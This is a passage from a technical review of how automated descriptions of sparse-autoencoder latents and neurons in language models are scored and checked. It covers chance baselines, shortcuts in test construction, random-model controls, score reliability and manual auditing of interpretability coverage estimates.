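If the two meanings are equally common, the score is 0.75, about the median for latents in Gemma 2 9B. If Socrates accounts for 80% of the activating passages, the score is 0.9, even though the description misses a fifth of them. Simulation is no stricter here, since its score would be roughly the square root of m, or 0.71 and 0.89 in these two cases.

A description can also hide the problem by naming something that both meanings share. *MetaSAEs* (2026) gives the example of a latent that responds both to cookies that people eat and to cookies that websites store. The description "the word cookies" would fit both. Another latent combines "too hot" with "me too", and a third combines sudden flashes with Adobe's Flash software. In each case, a second SAE, trained with a penalty on latents that can be broken down into others, had separate latents for the different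 senses. The language model's activations evidently distinguished the senses, and the first SAE had merged them. The paper presents these as individual cases, so they don't show how common such merging is.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in SAEs trained on GPT-2, between 18% and 32% of the active latents in each layer responded in much the same way to different senses of the same word. A dictionary four times as large had almost the same rate, so adding latents doesn't seem to solve the problem. One latent responded similarly to the different senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell".

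Whether such latents count as explained depends on the claim being made. If a latent activates on the spelling of "cell" regardless of meaning, "the word cell" describes it accurately, and the latent arguably has only one meaning. But it is not evidence that the model is representing the topic of biology. The latent with 232 words has no obvious description, even one based on spelling.

One solution is to allow more than one description per unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this for language models and reports more accurate descriptions than methods that give each unit only one. To measure coverage, the set of descriptions should be scored together on all the text that activates the unit.

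Conversely, one function can be split across several latents. Zhang and Wang found two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M that respond to different words, one to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". The first activated 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together on only 7 tokens. Yet their decoder directions were similar, and adding either one to the model's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way. Good descriptions of both would count as two explained latents, although much of their effect on the output is the same.

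## Setting the bar above chance, shortcuts and noise

Coverage depends on the bar, and a bar that looks demanding can be easy to clear. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with encoders frozen at their random starting values, so training could adjust only each latent's threshold and output direction. About 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7 on detection, so a bar of 0.7 would give this partly random dictionary about 30% coverage.

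A unit's score should be higher than a useless description could plausibly get, and high enough for the reader's purpose. More test passages make it easier to rule out luck, but they don't make a description more useful. Over 1,000 passages, a balanced accuracy of 0.55 is very unlikely to be luck, yet the scorer still misjudges 45% of the passages. A reader who wants to claim that descriptions account for at least half the variance in each unit's activation, for example, needs simulation scores of at least 0.71. The checks for luck and shortcuts depend less on the purpose, and researchers can do them in steps.

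### Guessing and shuffled descriptions

On a test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages, random guessing gets 59 or more right about 4% of the time, so a bar of 0.59 accepts about one in 23 useless descriptions. With ten passages of each kind, the bar has to be 0.75 to keep lucky passes below 5%. Van der Ben and colleagues used a detection test of that size, and 258 latents from Pythia-160M averaged 0.655 on the Pile. An average that high over so many latents is far above what chance would produce, but a typical latent's own score could be luck.

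Lucky passes matter most when few units pass. If a share q of the units passes, and a useless description passes with probability α, then:

share with useful descriptions ≈ (q − α) / (1 − α)

This assumes that every useful description passes. With α at 4.4%, a 50% pass rate implies that about 48% of descriptions are useful, while a 10% pass rate implies that only about 6% are.

A useless description can also score well if it is vague enough to fit many units. Researchers can check for this by scoring each unit with descriptions written for other units. Paulo and colleagues found that a typical mismatched description does no better than guessing, so the bar should be set near the top of the mismatched scores, for example at the score that only 5% of them exceed.

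Chen ran this control with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On detection for 50 latents, Jev scored 0.80 with the real descriptions and 0.50 with shuffled ones, so it was using the descriptions.

But shuffling can miss shortcuts. Chen also trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a latent, and it reached a mean correlation of 0.53 with the descriptions. It scored only 31% as high with shuffled descriptions, but a copy trained without any descriptions scored 83% as high. Evidently, a wrong description can mislead a scorer that would otherwise do well from the structure of the test alone.

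### Rules that never read the description

An explanation-free rule ignores both the description and the text of the passages. It uses only traces of how someone built the test, such as the number of marked tokens. Chen looked for such rules in four public pipelines and examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs most closely. A typical run has 20 activating passages of 17 tokens and five inactive ones. The program builds them like this:

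- It cuts each activating passage around the latent's strongest activation, which therefore usually falls on the ninth token.
- It marks every token in that passage whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum.
- It counts the tokens with any activation at all in each activating passage, averages the counts and rounds up to get a number n.
- It marks n tokens in each inactive passage, choosing the positions with a random number generator that it resets to the same seed each time.

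More tokens have some activation than reach 30% of the maximum, so inactive passages get more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 for activating passages. A rule can exploit this by accepting every passage except those with exactly n marks. Over 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen latents from GPT-2 small, this counting rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.838. In one run, every inactive passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so the rule got all 25 right.

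The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code. The rebuilt marks are probably correct, because running the code also reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs checked.

One objection is that the counting rule needs n, which the program calculates from the true activations. Chen therefore tried a rule that accepts any passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. It scored 0.905 on the same runs. Chen then tested this rule, fixed in advance, on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 compared with 0.844 for the language models. The evidence is weaker for Gemma 2 2B, which had only 27 runs. The rule that uses n scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794, but the rule that doesn't use n scored 0.837, which is too close to the language models' score to establish a difference with so few runs.

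EleutherAI's current software has a different flaw. It always marks the same position in inactive passages, but only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. A rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. SAEBench shows passages without marks, so no rule based on marks can work on it.

Simulation tests can also have shortcuts, such as token position. In 91.3% of the activating Neuronpedia passages, the strongest activation is on the middle token. Predicting activity only on the middle token gives a mean correlation of 0.732, while Jev, given the real descriptions, averaged only 0.478 on 49 of these latents.

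**Passage averages.** The top-and-random passages that OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL reward anyone who can tell the active passages from the others, even without knowing which tokens are active. Suppose a test has two passages of four tokens, and the neuron's activation is 8 on one token of the first passage and 0 everywhere else. Predicting 2, the true average, on every token of the first passage and 0 on the second gives a correlation of 0.38. In general, a predictor that knows only each passage's true mean activation scores:

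η = √( Σ nₛ(āₛ − ā)² / Σ(aₛₜ − ā)² )

Here aₛₜ is the activation on token t of passage s, āₛ is the average for that passage, nₛ is its number of tokens and ā is the overall average. A prediction that gives every token in a passage the same value can score no higher than η.

On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen found that η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations from the descriptions averaged 0.160. The predictor behind η requires the true activations, so nobody could use it in practice. But OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most active passages first, and predicting activity on just those five scores 0.227. This beat GPT-4's simulation on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 didn't see the passages in this order, so it can't have used this shortcut.

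A scorer can deserve credit for recognising active passages, for instance when the description correctly names their subject. To test whether it can also locate the active tokens, one can subtract each passage's average from both the true and the predicted activations before calculating the correlation. After this subtraction, the correlation for GPT-4's simulations was 0.143, so they contained some information about individual tokens.

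### What the shortcuts mean for published scores

A shortcut can exist without language models using it. Chen rebuilt the GPT-2 small fuzzing items so that each inactive passage had the same pattern of marks as an activating one. The counting rule's score fell to 0.50, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001, and Gemma 3 27B scored slightly higher without the shortcut. It is less clear whether Gemini 2.0 Flash avoided shortcuts. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token had no mark. Such passages may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate for them fell by less than four points.

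The experiments also don't show that published rankings are wrong. For 49 latents, Jev's scores on the Neuronpedia passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on passages cut at random positions, and 0.51 with the middle-token rule's scores. Chen then tested whether this comparison would detect a position shortcut planted in new test passages. It never did, but the shortcut raised scores without reordering the latents much, which left little for the comparison to detect.

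Chen also rechecked the published difference between the 131,000-latent and 16,000-latent SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. Removing the marking shortcut changed the gap by only 0.004. This is limited support for the published ranking, because Llama's scores didn't reproduce it and slightly favoured the smaller SAE with either set of marks, though that difference could have been chance.

The shortcuts are a bigger problem for coverage than for rankings alone, because coverage also depends on the level of each score. Under Chen's standard, a score counts as evidence about a description only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and a shuffled description doesn't also beat that rule. On the original Neuronpedia items, this would set the bar at about 0.97, and few latents would count as explained even if the scorer had read every description carefully.

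Rebuilding the items so that the rules fail is better. Matching the marks makes them fail in fuzzing, and in simulation, cutting passages at random positions lowers the middle-token rule's correlation to 0.003. On passages cut this way, Jev scored 0.331 with real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Passage averages still carried some information (η = 0.166), but most of Jev's score came from distinguishing tokens within passages.

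### Random models

A description can pass all these checks and still describe something the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of untrained ones:

- the original models before any training
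- models with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- models randomised in the same way, except for the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start and end of the model

As a control, they also fed the trained models a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two model sizes and got similar results.

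The likely reason is that even a random network responds to the same word similarly each time. An SAE can therefore find latents for individual words, which are easy to describe. One latent from an untrained model responded to the word "papers", and the explainer described it correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread across different tokens. The spread was usually narrower in the random models, and it grew with depth only in the trained model. At 6.9 billion parameters, only the trained model had latents that both responded to a wide variety of tokens and scored well.

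Bricken and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2023. In their one-layer model, automated scores clearly separated the latents of the trained model from those of a copy with shuffled weights. The two results may be compatible, because Heap and colleagues found that random models scored relatively poorly at the smallest size, Pythia-70M, and that the gap between random and trained models narrowed as models grew. They also cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because individual words and concepts are rare, and that a random network preserves this rarity.

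Whether the random model's scores should raise the bar depends on the claim. "The word papers" may completely describe a latent in a trained model, and that explains the latent in the ordinary sense. But if 60% of latents pass in the trained model and 50% pass in a randomised copy, the 60% is weak evidence that the descriptions capture what the model learned. A claim about learned computation therefore needs a random-model control, and preferably also a measure such as the spread over tokens.

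### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. Their main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. One baseline froze the decoder's directions at random values, another froze the encoder's weights at random values, and a third let each decoder direction move at most 37 degrees from its random starting point.

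The third baseline did almost as well as a fully trained SAE. In samples of 200 latents per SAE, its latents averaged 0.88 on detection, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. In another SAE design, it reproduced 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained version. The random baselines also scored close to trained SAEs on two other tests, with 0.69 compared with 0.72 for finding a latent that tracks a given concept, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

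The 0.88 is less damaging than it looks, because that baseline is only partly random. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, where 1 means identical. But a direction that moves 37 degrees from its starting point can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, so the baseline's directions could still learn a lot. The baseline's encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when a latent activates, which is all that detection tests.

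The random encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline for explanation scores, and it differed much more from the trained SAE. The trained SAE's mean of 0.90 implies that at least about two thirds of its latents scored above 0.7, compared with 30% for the random encoder. Still, the 30% is a warning about the bar, because those latents passed even though their triggers were random combinations of a trained model's activations.

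Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore did not guarantee that the latents matched the features that produced the data.

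### Scores that change from run to run

A unit can score above every baseline in one run and fall short in the next. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this variation on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B by changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used four text collections, five samples of ten passages from the 100 that most strongly activated each latent, two explainers, and three rewordings of each description, with Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout.

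They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between units / (variance between units + variance within units)

The variance between units comes from lasting differences in their scores, and the variance within units comes from differences between repeated scores of the same unit. An ICC of 1 means repeated scores agree perfectly, and an ICC near 0 means two scores of the same unit are no more alike than scores of two different units. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

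| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference to its score except in fuzzing, though Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the new wordings, which may have made the difference smaller. Changing the passages made a large difference. One Pythia latent got nearly identical descriptions about algebraic equations from all five samples, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that descriptions agree therefore can't replace repeating the test.

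Some of the instability in simulation affected all latents together. The mean score over Pythia's latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five samples, and Apertus's means rose and fell in the same order. With more than 150 latents in each mean, luck can't explain such large differences. Perhaps something about how each sample was built, such as the order of its passages, shifted every score. The ICC counts a shared shift as noise, although such a shift wouldn't change which latents score highest. The rankings were also unstable, so the latents' individual scores must have been noisy too.

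A low ICC can also mean that the units hardly differ. In the sampling experiment, Pythia's detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.055 in each run. With an ICC of 0.18, the noise in one latent's score was about 0.05, the same as the effect of changing one verdict among 20 passages. The test can't rank the latents, but it can still show that most of them fall well short of a bar as distant as 0.9.

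### What noise does to the tails

The highest scores in a noisy test belong mostly to units that were both fairly good and lucky. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a unit's stable score is:

estimate = mean + ICC × (observed score − mean)

Pythia's detection results across text collections have a mean near 0.65 and an ICC near 0.15. With those values, a latent that scores 0.90 in one run has an estimated stable score of 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.25, or about 0.69. A latent that scores 0.45 has an estimated stable score of 0.62. The two latents' scores differ by 0.45 in one run, but their estimated stable scores differ by only about 0.07.

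Noise also distorts coverage. If the observed scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the stable scores have one of only √0.15 × 0.10, or about 0.04:

| Bar | Units that pass in one run | Units with a stable score above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 84% | 99.5% |
| 0.65 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 0.5% |

A single run overstates coverage when the bar is above the mean and understates it when the bar is below. At a bar of 0.75, nearly all the passing units in this example would have passed by luck.

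Averaging repeated runs reduces the problem. The reliability of an average over k runs is:

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.15, averaging six runs raises reliability to 0.51, and averaging 17 raises it to 0.75. A latent that averages 0.90 over six runs has an estimated stable score of 0.78, compared with 0.69 if the 0.90 came from a single run. To avoid repeating every test 17 times, researchers can repeat the tests fewer times on a random subset of units, estimate the ICC, and use it to correct the distribution of scores. Repeating the tests only on the highest-scoring units would bias the estimate, because the ICC depends on how much units differ in general.

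### Specialised units or a noisy test

Low agreement between text collections is harder to interpret than low agreement between samples of the same text. A latent may have a clear meaning in ordinary prose and a different one, or none, in code. Its scores should then differ, and averaging them would hide a real difference in meaning.

On the Pile, the explainer described one of Pythia's latents as covering products, services or technical processes, with a simulation score of 0.81. On Wikipedia, it described the same latent as covering disclosures and directives, with a score of 0.44. But the algebra latent's scores varied by more than twice that gap between samples from a single collection. With only one score per collection, nobody can tell whether the difference on Wikipedia comes from specialisation or from the choice of passages.

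The overall results suggest that much of the variation is noise. Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores differed about as much between the Pile and C4, both general web text, as between the Pile and a collection of code. If specialisation were the main cause, the difference between the Pile and C4 should be smaller. For Pythia's detection scores, agreement was only slightly lower across collections (ICC 0.15) than across samples (ICC 0.18). This comparison is rough, because the collection experiment used each latent's ten strongest passages while the sampling experiment drew from the top 100. For Apertus's detection scores, agreement was better across collections than across samples.

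A fairer test would score each unit on at least two separate samples from every collection. If a latent scores 0.82 and 0.80 on code but 0.55 and 0.57 on Wikipedia, it is probably specialised, and coverage should be stated separately for each collection. If it scores 0.82 and 0.56 on code and 0.79 and 0.55 on Wikipedia, the test is noisy and the latent needs more runs.

Scores can also be stable across text collections when each description fits only one of them. Another Pythia latent had a description about bacteria on the Pile, with a simulation score of 0.87, and one about computer viruses on code, with a score of 0.79. The bacteria description would presumably fail on the code. Testing each description on passages from the other collections would reveal this. The latent should count as explained across all of them only if a single description, perhaps one that mentions both kinds of infection,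 passes on every collection.

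## Checking why a unit scored low or high

A low score shows that one description, applied by one scorer to one set of passages, predicted a unit's activity badly. Another description might still predict it well. A high score shows only that the description predicted the activity well on those passages. Someone has to inspect a sample of the units to learn how often low and high scores are misleading.

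### Drawing and reading the sample

The inspector should draw one random sample from all the units below the bar and another from all those above it. The very lowest and highest scorers are also worth checking, but their error rates don't apply to the many units nearer the bar. Checking 100 units on each side takes a few hours. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers spent about a minute per latent judging descriptions of latents from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. A slower second reading of 233 latents took about two minutes each.

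For each unit, the inspector can proceed as follows:

1. Read about 20 activating passages from across the unit's range, without seeing the score or the machine's description, and write down what they have in common, if anything.
2. Reveal the description and decide whether it fits the passages.
3. If the unit scored low, score the same description again on fresh passages to rule out noise, and then with a stronger scorer. If it still scores low, try new descriptions, and finally a description of the unit's effect on the output.
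4. If the unit scored high, write new sentences that fit the description and others that nearly fit, and run the model on them.

Reading the description before the passages can lead a researcher to misjudge it. One of the three researchers read the machine-written descriptions first. For a latent described as "missing", this researcher looked for that idea in the passages, found few matches and rejected the description, but later noticed passages such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The same researcher reversed two other decisions in this way. The two who started with the passages didn't have this problem.

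The inspector also needs a rule for vague wording. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it isn't obvious whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. Including some units paired with other units' descriptions shows how often the inspector accepts a wrong description.

The retests in step 3 separate four causes of a low score:

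| Cause | Result of the retests |
|---|---|
| Poor description | a new description passes with the same scorer |
| Poor scorer | the same description passes with a stronger scorer or a person |
| Unit better described by its output | only a description of the unit's effect passes |
| No short description | nothing passes |

### Poor descriptions

If descriptions are the problem, more attempts should help. Choi and colleagues sampled up to 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 random Llama neurons and kept the best one. The average best score followed a power law with a ceiling, which has the form:

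average best score ≈ c − a × k⁻ᵇ

Here k is the number of descriptions, c is the ceiling, and a and b are positive constants. A curve fitted to the first 25 descriptions correctly predicted the average for up to 50. Gains shrink quickly on such a curve. If b were 0.5, for example, increasing the descriptions from one to four would halve the distance to the ceiling, and halving it again would take 16 descriptions.

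The ceiling depends on both the explainer and the neurons. After Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the explainer on its own best descriptions, the ceiling rose, and 50 samples from the new version did as well as an estimated 150 from the old one. A neuron that still scores low after 50 attempts may therefore be too hard only for that explainer. The curve is also an average, so it doesn't show how many low-scoring neurons would reach a given score.

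Training an explainer on feedback from the model it explains can help more than repeated sampling. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an explainer the direction of a latent and had it propose several descriptions. Another language model wrote texts to fit each description, and the researchers ran those texts through the model that the latent came from. They then trained the explainer to prefer descriptions whose texts activated the latent strongly.

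On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, texts written from Neuronpedia's default descriptions, which came from GPT-4o-mini, activated the latent 21% of the time. Texts written from the new explainer's descriptions did so 46% of the time. Much of that gain didn't need special training, since descriptions by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 40%.

One latent had the default description "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML written from that description did not activate the latent. The new description named the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and a text written from it produced an activation of 136. The highest recorded activation had been 81, so the stored examples had evidently missed some of the text that activates the latent most strongly.

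This test favours narrow descriptions, because one that names only a latent's strongest trigger can get a perfect result even if it misses most of the latent's other activations. Inspectors should therefore also score any new description on passages from the whole activation range that they did not use to choose it.

### Poor scorers

Choi and colleagues' neuron descriptions scored 0.23 higher on average with one scorer than with another. Changing the scorer had a smaller effect when Paulo and colleagues tried three prompted scorers on SAE latents. Median simulation scores were 0.26 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.29 with the 70-billion-parameter version and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On detection, the easier task, the medians were 0.70, 0.74 and 0.72 in the same order, so the strongest model didn't give the highest scores.

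Tian and colleagues found that some latents with low interpretability scores responded reliably to new text resembling their examples. When the researchers inspected these latents, most looked interpretable, and they blamed the low scores on noise in the automated test. They give no count and inspected only low scorers that had responded reliably to the new text, so this doesn't show what share of all low scores are mistakes.

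A scorer's errors can also come from a vague description. Paulo and colleagues discuss a latent with a simulation score of only 0.04, described as verbs, prepositions and adverbs that "connect clauses or indicate direction, movement, or progression". In one passage, the scorer predicted activity on "waited" and missed the real activation in "to close down". The description could fit either, so a stronger scorer might do no better. A good way to check is to have a person take the same test using only the description. If the person also fails, the description is probably the problem.

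### Units better described by their output

Some latents have a clear effect on what the model writes but no clear pattern in the text that activates them. One latent in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score is only 0.6, because it activates wherever such words are likely to come next, and those places have little else in common. Describing those places fully would require describing how the model predicts these words.

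Paulo and colleagues developed an intervention score for such cases. They amplify the latent while the model writes, then ask how much more probable the description becomes to a scorer that reads the result:

S = average log p(z | text written with the latent amplified) − average log p(z | ordinary text)

Here z is a description of the latent's effect. The amplification must shift the model's predictions by the same amount for every latent. Otherwise, a latent could score well just because very strong amplification made the model repeat a few words.

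In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so latents with poor input descriptions tended to have slightly better output descriptions. Latents from the trained SAE also had higher intervention scores than those from a random one. But in early layers, intervention scores were low for nearly all latents, so this method won't find good output descriptions for many of the latents with low fuzzing scores there.

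*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of description on thousands of units. One of its methods multiplies a unit's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token predictions. An explainer then describes the tokens that the unit promotes or suppresses most. This method needs no example text and very little compute.

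Each description was tested in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones, and the description passed if the fitting sentences activated the unit more on average than the neutral ones. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, each written with a different unit amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description. A judge who guessed would be right 33% of the time.

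| Source of the description | Gemma 2 2B latents: input | Gemma 2 2B latents: output | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons: input | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 57% | 49% | 86% | 37% |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | 50% | 57% | 71% | 46% |
| Examples and output data combined | 67% | 65% | 86% | 42% |

The latents in this table come from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Combining the two kinds of evidence clearly helped for these latents, though about a third still failed each test. For neurons, no method did much better than guessing on the output test, so low-scoring neurons are less likely than low-scoring latents to turn out to have a simple effect on the output.

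The inputs that activate a unit can differ in meaning from the words it promotes. For example, one latent was active on phrases about bidding and competition but promoted words for war, as in "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 latents whose descriptions passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 latents. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 had descriptions with no clear relation.

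Researchers can also use output descriptions to find text that activates latents that seemed dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 latents that Neuronpedia listed as never active and built prompts from the tokens each latent promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Nearly three quarters of the successes needed just a start-of-text marker and one other token. Such prompts are very unlike ordinary text, so the result shows that these latents can activate but doesn't show that they do anything important in normal use.

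Whether an output description explains a unit depends on the claim being made. Someone steering the model needs this description, but it doesn't predict when the unit will be active, so it shouldn't count towards coverage of activity.

### Units with no short description

The last cause is hard to establish because someone could always find a better description. Reporting how many attempts failed, and with which explainer, is safer.

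Kim and colleagues provide the most direct estimate of how often the latent itself is the problem. Their three researchers each sorted all 16,384 latents into five categories, reading about 100 by hand and training a classifier to label the rest. They judged 45% to 51% of latents well explained and another 43% to 46% noisy, meaning that the activating passages had no coherent pattern. The explainers had missed a pattern in the wording or context for only 5% to 9% of latents. The remaining latents, fewer than 60 in each researcher's results, split a concept arbitrarily with a similar latent.

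The classifier's labels were poor, so these figures are weak evidence that better explainers would fix few of the failures. Kim and colleagues compared all the labels with a reference set that one of them had made with help from a language model. Averaged over the five categories, F1 was 0.60 to 0.65 for the hand labels and only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's labels. Of the 81 failures that the hand labels attribute to either the explainer or a noisy latent, 20 (25%) were due to a missed pattern, compared with 14% in the full results. The 25% isn't a reliable estimate either, because the latents read by hand were not a random sample.

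The noisy category probably also includes some latents that have an explanation. The researchers saw only activating passages, so the reputation latent might well have looked noisy to them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that latents with several meanings and latents best described by their output may need their own categories. The 43% to 46% figure therefore probably overstates the share of latents that nobody could describe.

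### High scores that fail on new text

Huang and colleagues audited descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, more than the roughly 1,000 OpenAI reported, and picked 300 at random. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each one. Precision was the share of these sentences that activated the neuron. To measure recall, the researchers searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the passages fit the description.

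Average precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the text that fit a neuron's description didn't activate it. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the text that activated a neuron didn't fit its description. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for randomly paired descriptions, so the descriptions were informative. Descriptions of spelling or word form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

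Within this group, simulation scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a neuron scoring 0.95 was no more likely to have a high F1 than one scoring 0.80. A weak correlation isn't surprising over such a narrow range of scores. The audit was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero, so a description that fits only a neuron's strong activations would have low recall.

The errors suggest what kinds of new sentences to write. A neuron described as responding to days of the week did not respond to "Thursday" at the start of a sentence but did respond to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, was about equally active on big or major ones. Huang and colleagues read 100 descriptions with recall errors and found opposites like this in at least 6. Most errors involved text that was unrelated to the description but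 still formed a coherent group, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

The same researchers tested whether the described neurons matter to the model's output. They chose tasks that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the activations of some neurons with the same neurons' activations from another prompt, such as one about the year 2000. If these neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001.

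On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions and scores worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for neurons related to numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, but a large effect still required hundreds of neurons, and no single neuron changed the answer on any task.

That is strong evidence against using these descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are wrong about when neurons activate, since a neuron can respond reliably to years without influencing the answer much. The experiment also covered neurons with a wide range of scores, not just the 300 from the audit.

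**Latents that don't respond to similar text.** For each latent, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating passages and had it write similar ones. About 6% of the latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 responded to no more than half of the new passages. GPT-4.1-mini was never given a description of the latent, so a poor description can't explain these failures.

When Tian and colleagues added machine-written descriptions to the prompt in early trials, the new passages became less likely to activate the latent. They suspected that some descriptions were too general. Without descriptions, the passages activated the latent 85% to 94% of the time on average, depending on the dictionary. In the experiments by He and colleagues, texts written from Neuronpedia's default descriptions did so only 16% to 38% of the time, depending on the model and layer. The two studies used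 different models, and Tian and colleagues tested only fairly common latents that still activated on shortened versions of their own examples. Even so, the gap suggests that for such latents, imprecise descriptions cause more failures on new text than the latents themselves do.

A latent can fail to activate on text that fits its explanation because another latent activates instead. Kim and colleagues found a latent that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. The explanation "words starting with sta" would probably score well on random passages, and an inspector would find the exception only if they happened to try "state". A good way to find such exceptions is to look at the latents with the most similar directions.

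### Correcting an estimate of 30% unexplained

Suppose 30% of a large set of units score below the bar, and an inspector checks 100 random units from each side. The results are invented:

- Of the low scorers, 10 already had a good description that the scorer had misapplied. Another 25 passed with a new description, 15 passed only with a description of their output, and 50 never passed.
- Of the high scorers, 10 had a description that failed on new text.

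If u is the share of units below the bar, a is the share of low scorers that count as explained after the check (the false-low rate), and b is the share of high scorers that don't (the false-high rate), then:

corrected share unexplained = u × (1 − a) + (1 − u) × b

| What counts as explained | False-low rate | False-high rate | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing description is good | 10% | 10% | 34% |
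| The existing or a new input description is good | 35% | 10% | 26.5% |
| Any input or output description is good | 50% | 10% | 22% |

Only the 34% figure applies to the current descriptions. The lower figures estimate how much would remain unexplained if someone gave every low-scoring unit the same extra attempts and left the high-scoring units' descriptions unchanged. Reporting 22% before making those attempts would overstate the current coverage.

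Mistakes among the high scorers matter more because high scorers outnumber low scorers. Each failure among the 100 high scorers raises the estimate by 0.7 points, while each success among the low scorers lowers it by 0.3. If the only high scorers to fail were latents that ignore at least half of similar text, at the 6% rate Tian and colleagues found, they would add about 4 points to the estimate.

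The small sample leaves some uncertainty. With n units checked on each side, the standard error is:

√( u² × a(1 − a)/n + (1 − u)² × b(1 − b)/n )

For the first row this is 2.3 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 29% to 39%. Checking 300 high scorers instead of 100 would narrow the range to about 31% to 37%, while checking 300 low scorers would hardly narrow it.

The formula also assumes that the inspector is right. If the inspector accepts one bad description in ten, all 10 of the low scorers' descriptions judged good could be mistakes. The borrowed descriptions mixed into the sample give an estimate of that rate, and a second inspector can help with the doubtful cases. In Kim and colleagues' study, combining all three researchers' labels gave an F1 of 0.62, compared with about 0.4 for each researcher alone, mainly because hand labels replaced many of the classifier's labels.

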